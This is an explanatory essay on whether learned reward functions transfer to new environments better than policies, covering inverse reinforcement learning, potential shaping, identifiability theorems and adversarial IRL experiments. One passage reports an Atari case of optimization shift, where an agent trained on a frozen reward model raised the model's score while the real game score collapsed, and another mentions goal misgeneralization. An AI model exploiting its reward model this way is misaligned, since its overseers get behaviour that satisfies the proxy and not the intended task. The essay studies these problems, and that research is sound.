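# Do learned objectives generalize across environments better than the policies trained on them?

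## The claim that goals transfer better than skills, and how to test it

An old and often repeated claim in machine learning is that reward functions carry over to new environments better than policies do. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. A reward function scores situations or actions by how far they are what somebody wants, and actions are then computed from it. Similarly, a driver who has memorized the turns, however well he carries them out, can't find a way around a closed road unless he also knows the destination.

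In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of how people choose routes, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a policy can be accurate at each junction and still fail to reach the destination after a road closure. They also warn that a reward that reproduces how people travel today may not give a credible prediction of what they will do when a road closes.

### Policies, rewards and dynamics

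At each step an agent finds itself in a state $s$ (for the driver, the junction where the car stands) and takes an action $a$ (a turn). The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$. A closed road is a change in the dynamics, because the same turn no longer leads to the same place. The reward function $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to each step, perhaps 100 for arriving and minus 1 for every minute on the road. Adding up the rewards of a whole trip gives the return,

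$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state, and the value of a state is the return to expect when starting there and following $\pi$. The best policy has the highest value in every state. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) it takes this form, with the symbols changed to match the ones above:

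$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Here $V^*(s')$ is the value of the next state under the best policy. The formula is a one-step lookahead that selects the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future value.

It is hard to write a reward function by hand for a goal like "drive considerately", so researchers often fit one to data instead. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known case in which researchers inferred a helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

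Comparisons are less work for the human, who only has to pick the better of two stretches of behaviour. Researchers can also use labelled examples of finished and unfinished tasks to train a goal classifier, which detects from images or states whether the agent has achieved the task. They then use the classifier's output as the reward. People can also score individual time steps, which *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) lists as an option alongside comparisons and demonstrations.

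Each of these produces a learned reward, or reward model, which affects behaviour only when someone uses it to train or plan a policy. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the expert's actions without inferring a reward.

### The claim and the argument for it

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the claim its best-known wording in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's 2018 introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans*, quotes this line to explain why anyone would want to infer a reward. Ng and Russell also made a milder claim, reproduced in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that the reward "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior". A reward is more succinct than a policy in the way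 that an address is shorter than a set of directions covering every junction where a car might be.

Arora and Doshi credit the "transferable" part to Russell and state it more strongly. They think even a slight change in the environment, such as a different amount of noise in the dynamics, will probably make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function at most needs to be extended to cover new states.

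The idea later appeared in work on making AI systems do what their users intend. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback and then training a policy against it, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They expected this separation to let engineers switch to a more capable agent while keeping the reward model, and to help them tell a bad objective from a good one badly executed. They were more guarded about transfer than Ng and Russell. They wrote that unfamiliar inputs are a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy, though further training can sometimes correct the policy if the reward model still works.

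The argument for the claim comes from the formula for the best policy, which depends on both the reward $r$ and the dynamics $P$. The dynamics enter both directly and through $V^*$, which sums rewards along future paths. A policy stores only the result of this calculation, so when the dynamics change, it still reflects the old ones. The reward function does not depend on $P$, so one can combine it with the new dynamics and solve again for the best policy in the new environment.

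For the true reward this holds by definition. A standard measure makes that plain: suboptimality, the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a learned reward $\hat r$ under dynamics $P$ as

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat r, P) = V_P^{*}(r) - V_P^{\pi_P(\hat r)}(r)$$

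where $\pi_P(\hat r)$ is the policy that is best for the learned reward under those dynamics, and both terms measure value by the true reward $r$. (Their version also gives the policy a bonus for randomness, which does not affect the point.) Put $\hat r = r$ and the loss is zero under any dynamics whatever. Nobody needs an experiment to establish that.

The effect of a change in dynamics on a policy is less clear-cut than Arora and Doshi suggest. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) derives a condition under which a near-optimal policy stays near-optimal. In practice, the condition requires the dynamics to remain highly similar in the states that matter. For example, roadworks in a suburb that a driver never visits would not make the driver's policy worse.

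The premise that needs experiments is that the *learned* reward contains only the goal. Ng and Russell knew that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a fitting procedure may choose one that also encodes facts about the old environment. Such an entangled reward gives the right behaviour only under the dynamics in which it was learned. A reward transfers if its best policy is also best under the true reward after the dynamics change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the old motivation for IRL but observe that this ambiguity makes it unclear whether a reward from IRL transfers at all.

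Adversarial imitation, a popular family of methods, trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses the classifier's output as a reward. According to *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022), that output depends on the environment's dynamics and on the particular policy that was learning at the time, so it cannot serve as a reward in other environments. An objective learned this way therefore transfers no better than the policy.

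### What can change between training and use

The argument applies when the dynamics change but the goal stays fixed, as when a road closes and the destination stays the same. The stored reward function is then still correct. If the task changes instead, as when the roads stay open but the destination moves, the old reward function is wrong, and a new policy trained on it will learn an efficient route to the old destination. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) tests the two changes separately as well as together, which is good practice because they have opposite effects on whether a stored reward remains valid.

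When only an environment's appearance changes, the goal and the dynamics stay the same. But policies and learned rewards often both work from camera images, so either can fail, and the reward has no built-in advantage. *Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations* (2023) describes this problem for rewards that score a learner by how closely it resembles an expert's recordings. Visual noise in the learner's camera images makes that resemblance hard to measure, even though the task is the same.

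The robot's body can change too. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), researchers learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forward. They then disabled its two front legs, so that it needed a different gait, and trained a new policy on that reward. Disabling legs is close to changing the dynamics, since the same commands now have different effects. A wholly new body may also have different joints, so that the old policy's outputs do not fit it, and may look different on camera.

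Finally, optimization shift is the change in the situations a reward must score that comes from training a policy against it. It can happen even if the environment stays the same. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the learned reward scores highly, including situations that were absent from the reward's training data and that it scores wrongly. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The score from the reward model rose during training while the actual game score collapsed. A cloned policy does not run this risk, because nobody optimizes anything against it. So an experiment that trains a new policy on an old reward in a new environment tests the effects of the new environment and of optimization shift at the same time.

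### Three ways to run the comparison

The usual transfer experiment compares a frozen policy from the old environment with a policy re-optimized in the new one on the learned reward. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) ran an early version in *Learning from Demonstrations: Is It Worth Estimating a Reward Function?*. They generated 100 small random environments, each with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions, and 2 to 5 possible next states for every action. In each environment they recorded an expert for 50 to 500 steps, then trained one behavioural cloning method and two IRL methods on the recordings. They then made 50 altered copies of every environment with new transition probabilities. The alterations never changed which states an action could lead to, so an outcome could become less likely but not impossible.

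The result depended on the true reward that the expert was pursuing. When every combination of state and action carried its own random reward, cloning did better than IRL, and even the expert's old policy lost little in the altered environments. Piot and colleagues suggest that with rewards everywhere, the right action depends little on what happens later, so the dynamics hardly matter. When at most one combination in fifty carried any reward, IRL did better than cloning. Given enough data, both IRL methods even lost less in the altered environments than the expert's old policy did when used there unchanged. This is a strong finding because a copying method can at best reproduce that policy. When rewards depended on the state alone, IRL had a larger advantage and needed less data to gain it.

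Part of that advantage doesn't come from transfer, though. With state-only rewards, IRL already beat cloning in the original environments. Theory had suggested otherwise, since Piot and colleagues had compared the known error bounds and concluded that estimating a reward only adds errors. The comparison also favored IRL, because the experimenters turned the learned reward into a policy using an algorithm that requires complete knowledge of the dynamics. The cloned policy got no information about the altered environment and no chance to adjust.

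Comparing a policy re-optimized on a learned objective with a frozen policy is unfair, because re-optimization involves extra planning or trial and error in the new environment, which the frozen policy doesn't get. If the re-optimized policy does better, some of the credit belongs to that extra work. Researchers still make such comparisons. For example, Villin and colleagues optimize a separate policy on the learned reward for each environment they test, while their imitation methods must use a single policy everywhere.

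Whether that is a defect depends on the question being asked. The comparison is the right one for an engineer who can retrain and wants to know what to keep from the old environment. *DrS* (2024), which presents a method for learning reusable robot rewards, answers the objection that a learned reward is redundant if one already has the policy by pointing out that the reward can be used to train a new policy when the dynamics change. To test whether the reward itself generalizes better, however, experimenters have to give the old policy the same amount of extra training, for instance by fine-tuning it using only a success-or-failure signal. (*DrS* mentions this alternative and rates it as less efficient in some situations.) They should also examine how the frozen policy fails, since it may have kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

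A fairer design trains both the policy and the reward on many environments. If a policy trained at only one level of gravity fails at another, the cause may be its narrow training more than a general limit of policies. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, trained a single imitation policy for the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in four settings that combined gravity at 50% or 150% of normal with body mass at 50% or 150% of normal. The policy performed well across the whole range in between.

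Villin and colleagues include that method, called RIME, in their own tests. They measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, again small random ones, after 100 demonstrations. When the training environments differed from one another to a similar degree, the worst loss (in hundredths of a unit of return) was 15.05 for a policy cloned in one environment, 4.91 for the single RIME policy without any re-optimization, and 3.15 for a reward learned by cycling through all the training environments. Most of the reward's apparent advantage over the cloned policy therefore came from the variety of its training data.

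When the environments were less evenly spread, RIME lost 24.47, more than plain cloning at 20.01, and the reward from cycling lost only slightly less than cloning, at 19.59. Only the methods that chose which environments to request demonstrations in did clearly better, and the best of them lost 12.63. So varied training can help a policy or a reward generalize, but not reliably.

Another test skips retraining and compares how accurately a reward model judges new inputs with how accurately a policy acts on the same inputs. This suits language models and large robot reward models, where training a new policy takes substantial resources, and it removes the advantage of the extra interaction that retraining provides. However, judging and acting are not scored on the same scale. A reward model that chooses at random between a good answer and a bad one is right half the time, whereas a robot that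 moves at random almost never opens a drawer.

Evaluating an outcome may also be easier than producing the right behaviour, and Leike and colleagues base their proposal on the assumption that this holds for many tasks. If they are right, a judge will outscore a policy on familiar inputs too, so its higher score on new inputs is no evidence that it generalizes better. The test should compare how much each one's score drops between familiar and new inputs, allowing for chance. Even a judge whose score barely drops has been tested only on a fixed set of examples, and training a policy against it will push the policy toward cases that the set left out.

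## Why behaviour in one environment does not fix the reward

A driver takes the same route to the harbour every morning. She may want to get to the harbour, or she may just like those streets. Both wishes produce the same trip, so an observer can't tell which one she has until a road closes and she has to choose between the harbour and the streets.

Ng and Russell call this problem "degeneracy" in the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give two extreme cases in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is better than another. A reward that gives a fixed amount for whatever the expert did, and nothing for anything else, also fits perfectly. But it only records the expert's actions, so an agent trained on it will repeat them in any environment.

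Those two are easy to spot. A larger family of alternatives contains rewards that look perfectly sensible.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described this family. Take any function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then change the reward, which may now also depend on the next state $s'$, to

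$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

At every step the agent loses reward equal to the potential of the state it leaves and gains reward equal to the discounted potential of the state it enters. Engineers often add such terms on purpose. If potentials rise towards the goal, the agent gets some reward for progress straight away and learns faster.

Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the payments cancel. What the agent collects on entering a state, it pays back one step later on leaving:

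$$G' = G + \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting state is left, and every route from that state loses the same amount, so the best route doesn't change. On an endless trip, discounting shrinks the final term to zero. For trips that end, the potential of the final state has to be zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this rule in its definition.

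The same fact can be stated in terms of advantages. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and let $V(s)$ be the state's value under the best policy. The advantage of the action, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) prove that shaping lowers $Q$ and $V$ by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages don't change. A policy that was worse than the best therefore stays worse by the same margin.

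Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, is certain to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

Nothing in the cancellation depends on the dynamics. If a learned reward takes the state that the agent actually enters as an input, the shaping term cancels in a new environment too, and the shaped reward transfers as well as the original. But many learned rewards take only the state and the action as inputs. Suppose that the old dynamics are deterministic, so that action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the state $T(s,a)$. The shaped reward then becomes

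$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this stops being potential shaping when the dynamics change. The action now leads to a different state, but the reward still adds the potential of the state that action used to reach. One step later, the reward subtracts the potential of the state the agent is actually in, so the two amounts no longer cancel.

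### Two exits

The problem appears even in a world with a single decision. An agent in state $S$ can go left or right. Going left takes it to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right runs it into a wall, so it stays in $S$ and gets no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

Going left is worth $Q(\text{left}) = 1$. Going right wastes a step, after which the agent can still go left, so $Q(\text{right}) = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The best policy goes left, so $V(S) = 1$, and the advantages are 0 for left and −0.1 for right.

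Suppose a learning method returns these advantages as the reward. It has made no error, since going left is still optimal. The advantages are the true reward after shaping with $\Phi(S) = 1$ and $\Phi(\text{goal}) = 0$, which gives $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ for left and $0 + 0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ for right.

The exits are then swapped, so that right leads to the goal and left to the wall. An agent trained on the learned reward in this new environment gets 0 for going left forever and −0.1 for going right, so it goes left and never reaches the goal. Suppose the same two numbers depended on the outcome instead of the action, with 0 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for staying in $S$. Going left forever would then give −0.1 at every step, or −1 in total after discounting, so the agent would go right.

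| Reward used for training after the swap | Left forever | Right | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward: 1 for reaching the goal | 0 | 1 | Goes right and reaches the goal |
| Advantages attached to the actions | 0 | −0.1 | Goes left and never reaches it |
| Advantages attached to the outcomes | −1 | 0 | Goes right and reaches the goal |

A frozen copy of the old policy would also go left forever. Retraining the agent with the entangled reward in the new environment therefore produces the same policy it had before.

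Real methods can produce rewards like this. Fu and colleagues show that in the simplest version of their adversarial method, a fully trained classifier yields exactly the advantages of the expert's policy. They call this reward "heavily entangled" because its score for each action depends on the best policy in the training environment.

### What randomness in the expert's behaviour reveals

Most theorems about recovering rewards assume an expert who isn't strictly optimal. A strictly optimal expert normally takes one action in each state, so an observer learns which action is best but not by how much. Cao and colleagues conclude that the observer can then say very little about the reward.

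The usual alternative is entropy regularization. The agent receives, on top of its reward, a bonus for varying its choices. The bonus is $\lambda$ times the entropy of the policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. With $Q$ and $V$ now including the bonus, the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$$

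Every action now has some chance of occurring, and better actions occur more often. Researchers use this as a rough model of people, who usually but not always do the sensible thing. In the two-exit world with $\lambda = 0.1$, such an expert goes left about 65% of the time. An observer who knows $\lambda$ can calculate from that frequency that left is better than right by about 0.06.

So the observer learns the size of the gap. But $Q$ adds the immediate reward to the value of what comes later, and the frequencies do not reveal how much of the gap comes from each. Cao and colleagues turned this into an exact description of every reward that fits a given policy. For any function $v(s)$ whatever, the reward

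$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

makes $\pi$ the best policy and $v$ its value function, and no other rewards do. The terms with $v$ are a shaping term with $\Phi = -v$, and the old dynamics $P$ are written into it.

In a grid of 100 cells with four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to one. The other 100 degrees of freedom are the values $v(s)$, one for each cell, and the behaviour gives no information about them.

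For one choice of $v$, the old dynamics inside $\log \pi$ exactly cancel those in the last term, leaving the true reward. Setting $v = 0$ instead gives $r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, an entangled reward that only encodes the old policy. Suppose an agent trains on this reward and also gets the entropy bonus. At each step, its expected reward plus bonus is zero if it chooses actions with the old probabilities and negative otherwise. This sum doesn't depend on where the actions lead, so the agent will relearn the old policy under any dynamics and any discount factor.

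Cao and colleagues argue that maximum entropy IRL, a popular group of methods, implicitly involves a similar choice. In their analysis, these methods treat the value function as constant, as if the expert considered only the immediate reward. That would favour the entangled solution unless something else restricts the reward, such as a short list of features it may depend on.

### Two experts with the same goal

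If the reward is hard to identify because behaviour reflects immediate and future reward together, then watching someone pursue the same goal where the same actions lead to different futures should help separate the two. For example, we could observe a second driver who has the same preferences but lives in a town where the bridge is closed.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts can be enough to determine the reward. They write the formula above once for each expert. Both versions equal the same reward, so subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and leaves linear equations in the two value functions. The 100-cell grid gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns. If the two environments differ in a way that Cao and colleagues call "value-distinguishing", the equations determine the value functions, and with them the reward, up to an added constant. The two experts may also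 share an environment and differ only in how strongly they discount the future.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets the condition to mean that identification fails if some potential in the first environment and a different potential in the second produce the same shaped reward. That shaped reward would then fit both experts' behaviour as well as the true reward does.

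Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into something that a computer can check. For each action $a$, let $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments. Put the matrices $I - \gamma_1 P^1_a$ and $I - \gamma_2 P^2_a$ side by side, and stack these blocks for all actions. The experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

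$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal S| - 1$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $k$ the number of actions. There are $2|\mathcal S|$ unknown values, and the missing 1 is the constant. The condition isn't hard to meet in small artificial worlds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. A 100-cell grid also passed when the only difference was that one expert's moves went astray 20% of the time and the other's 40%.

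The theorem requires the agent to keep collecting the leftover constant forever, even after an episode ends, so the constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best. In practice, it can matter if the agent stops collecting it when the episode ends. If the agent in the two-exit world got an extra 0.2 for every step before the end, staying forever would earn 2 and reaching the goal only 1.2.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather or stock market fluctuations, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A bonus for every sunny day would never alter anybody's decisions, so an expert's decisions can't reveal whether the expert receives it. But for the same reason, getting this bonus wrong does no harm as long as the agent can't affect the weather in the new environment either.

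Rolland and colleagues therefore considered a weaker condition, which requires transfer only to one particular third environment. Every reward that fits the first two experts gives the best policy in the third environment if and only if observing an expert there would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a windy grid where the wind direction was part of the state and only its probabilities varied between environments. As the theorem predicts, they could not recover the reward. But after four experts, more experts added no information about it, and the imperfect reward still produced the best policy under wind probabilities that none of the experts had faced.

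A model of company investment gave a similar result. The matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification. Rewards learned from firms facing random productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 still gave the right behaviour for shocks of size 0.6. Rolland and colleagues could also recover the reward exactly by assuming in advance that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and investment.

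All of this assumes an expert whose randomness follows the formula. If the expert is strictly optimal, a learner can still recover a reward that depends only on the state, provided it can design the tasks itself. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a simple procedure. In each state, the expert can either stay or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and watches what the expert does. If the expert stays, the hidden reward plus the known amount must be at least zero. Each demonstration halves the remaining uncertainty in every state at once, so ten demonstrations narrow the range of possible values for each state's reward from 2 to about 0.002. Few real experts would go through this procedure. Villin and colleagues have since derived bounds on how many demonstrations a learner needs when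 it can only choose from a fixed set of environments.

### From exact policies to a finite number of demonstrations

The two-expert theorems assume that the observer knows each expert's action probabilities exactly, but real observers must estimate them from a limited number of recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with an example that the resulting errors can ruin transfer even when the rank condition holds.

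Their example has two states, A and B, and the true reward is 1 for being in B. In the first environment, the agent moves to A with 75% probability, whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 25%, but one action in A raises it by a tiny $\beta$. Since the actions make almost no difference, both experts choose almost at random. The reverse of the true reward, which penalizes B, therefore fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero, and an observer with perfect knowledge could tell the two rewards apart by the second expert's slight preference, but with a finite number of recordings, chance variation can hide that preference. In a third environment, where an agent in B can decide whether to stay, an agent trained on the reversed reward learns to leave.

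So the useful question is how different the two environments are, and a yes-or-no test can't answer it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference by angles. The shaping terms that are invisible in one environment form a flat subspace within the space of all rewards, like a plane in a room, and those of the other environment form a second one. The two subspaces always share the direction of adding a constant, so the first angle between them is zero. The second angle, $\theta_2$, shows how close they come to sharing another direction. The rank condition requires only that $\theta_2$ is not zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss in any new environment is at most

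$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ limits how far each expert falls short of the best policy under the learned reward, and $c$ depends on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the guarantee about four times weaker.

They tested the pattern in a windy grid, where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. They varied the chance that a gust would push the agent, from 1% to 100%. More frequent gusts made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where each command moved the agent in a different direction than before.

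The bound guarantees little in practice. Under ordinary entropy regularization it contains the factor $\exp\!\big(2R/(\lambda(1-\gamma))\big)$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor alone is nearly 500 million, and it grows rapidly as $\lambda$ shrinks and the expert becomes more predictable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the bound describes the worst case and the true constants may be much better. They also expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for strictly optimal experts without restricting the rewards.

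They also show that, without such a restriction, a reward learned from a single expert can't transfer exactly to every environment, even within a small neighbourhood of the old one. It does transfer approximately, and the error stays small as long as the new transition probabilities are close to the old ones. This does little to support the claim that rewards transfer better than policies, because, as *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* showed, a near-optimal policy can also perform well after small changes in the dynamics.

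### Why the standard models cannot guarantee transfer

The most discouraging result comes from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), which examines three standard models of how an expert's behaviour depends on the reward: strict optimality, entropy regularization and Boltzmann rationality. In Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its ordinary $Q$-value, so the expert acts a little randomly but does not plan for its own randomness. Even unlimited demonstrations from one environment cannot guarantee, under any of these models, that the learned reward gives the right optimal policy after an arbitrary change in the dynamics or the discount factor. Changing where the agent starts is harmless, because a policy that is best in every state is best from any starting point.

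Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state, so there is a second way, besides shaping, to change the reward without affecting behaviour. Suppose a road leads to town A half the time and to town B half the time. Adding 10 to the reward for arriving in A and subtracting 10 for arriving in B leaves the average reward unchanged, so the driver behaves as before. If the road later leads to A nine times out of ten, the same change adds an average of 8 points per trip, and it may change which road is best.

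Transitions that never happen are a bigger problem. In the original two-exit world, nobody can reach the goal by going right, so a learned reward can assign −100 to doing so without conflicting with any observation. After the swap, going right is the only way to reach the goal. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally in their 2022 paper that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, behaviour in the old one puts essentially no constraint on the expected reward in the new one.

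The discount factor causes trouble through shaping. The potential that an agent collects on entering a state cancels what it pays on leaving only if the shaping term and the agent use the same discount factor. If the reward contains $\gamma_{\text{old}}$ and the new agent uses $\gamma_{\text{new}}$, each step leaves over

$$(\gamma_{\text{old}} - \gamma_{\text{new}})\,\Phi(s')$$

This is a spurious reward for entering states with a high potential. It also causes errors before any transfer, because the learning method has to assume a discount factor for the expert. Skalse and Abate note that researchers usually pick this number somewhat arbitrarily. In the longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they add that people may not have a single discount factor, since behavioural research suggests that humans discount hyperbolically.

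In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a small change in the dynamics would do only a little harm, but in 2024 they found no such guarantee, however close the two environments are. This is consistent with the local transfer result of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour because the two analyses allow different rewards. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, the altered rewards for towns A and B could be plus and minus 10,000, and a shift in the odds from 50% to 51% would then change the average reward by 200 points per trip. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the reward and let it depend only on the state and the action, so a tiny shift in the odds can have only a small effect.

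Restrictions of this kind make the positive theorems possible, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold for restricted rewards. But these restrictions are also assumptions about the world, and they can be false. The two-expert theorems assume that both experts have the same reward $r(s,a)$ for each action in each state. The two-exit world violates that assumption if the reward of 1 is given for the move that reaches the goal, because that move is left before the swap and right afterwards, although the goal never changed. The assumption holds if the reward is given one step later, for being in the goal state. Fu and colleagues similarly made the learned reward depend on the state alone, which is enough for transfer under a further condition on the dynamics.

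## Transfer to a changed maze and a damaged robot: adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence that a learned reward can transfer where a policy fails comes from simulations of a small maze and a four-legged robot. Fu and colleagues used them to test adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which they designed to avoid entangled rewards.

AIRL and its predecessor, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), are both forms of adversarial imitation. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced GAIL in 2016. GAIL uses its classifier only to train its policy. Once training has fully succeeded, the learner behaves like the expert and the classifier outputs 0.5 for every input, so it can't serve as a reward in another environment. Fu and colleagues used GAIL's policy as their baseline.

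### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records each transition: the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$.
2. The classifier trains on these transitions and the expert's until it can tell them apart.
3. The learner converts the classifier's output into a reward and improves its policy on that reward.

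The probability that the classifier assigns to "this came from the expert" has a special form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ comes straight from the learner's policy, so the classifier only has to learn $f$. The reward in step 3 is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a,s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The second term acts as an entropy bonus. AIRL then splits $f$ into a reward and a potential-shaping term:

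$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half everywhere, so $e^f$ must equal the expert's action probability. For an expert with an entropy weight of 1, the log of that probability is the advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage equals $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Comparing this with the formula for $f$ gives $g = r$ and $h = V$, up to constants. The shaping is therefore all in $h$, and the engineer takes only $g$ to the new environment.

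This works only if $g$ does not take the action as input. If $g$ could depend on the action, $g(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ with $h = 0$ would fit the classifier equally well, and $g$ would be the same entangled reward that kept the agent in the two-exit world going left.

### The theorem behind the restriction

Fu and colleagues assume that the true reward depends only on the state. They prove that a learned reward which gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must then depend only on the state too. It can't depend on the action because, under some dynamics, every action in a given state leads to the same next state. The true reward makes no action there better than another, so a learned reward that is higher for one of them produces the wrong behaviour.

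As worded, the theorem also rules out any dependence on the next state. This is too strong, because potential shaping based on the state actually entered also transfers. The proof covers only a reward that depends on the action, in a three-state world much like the one with two exits.

Conversely, a companion theorem shows when a state-only reward will transfer. Suppose IRL finds a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour in a single environment. If that environment satisfies what Fu and colleagues call the decomposability condition, the reward equals the true one up to a constant and therefore transfers to all dynamics. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition requires that a chain of links connect every pair of states.

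A chessboard fails the condition if every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour. Each square is then linked only to squares of its own colour. The agent spends every other step on white whatever it does, so a bonus for white squares doesn't affect its behaviour and an observer can't detect it. If a new environment lets the agent stand still, the same bonus may keep it on a white square forever. If the expert's agent had been able to stand still in the original environment, the two colours would have been linked and an observer could have detected the bonus.

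### The two transfer tests

Fu and colleagues began with small random worlds of 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. State-only AIRL recovered that reward, and planning with it under new transition probabilities gave the best policy. When the learned reward also depended on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead, and planning with it in the new world did only slightly better than acting at random.

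In the maze, a simulated dot has to reach a goal behind a wall. During training the way around the wall is on the left, and in the test it is on the right. For the second task, Fu and colleagues used the running "ant" and shrank and disabled its two front legs for the test. In both tasks they learned a reward in the original environment and trained a new policy on it in the changed one. For comparison, they trained a policy on the true reward there and also ran GAIL's policy without further training. These are the average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

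| Policy in the changed environment | Maze | Damaged ant |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Newly trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Newly trained on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy from the old environment, unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

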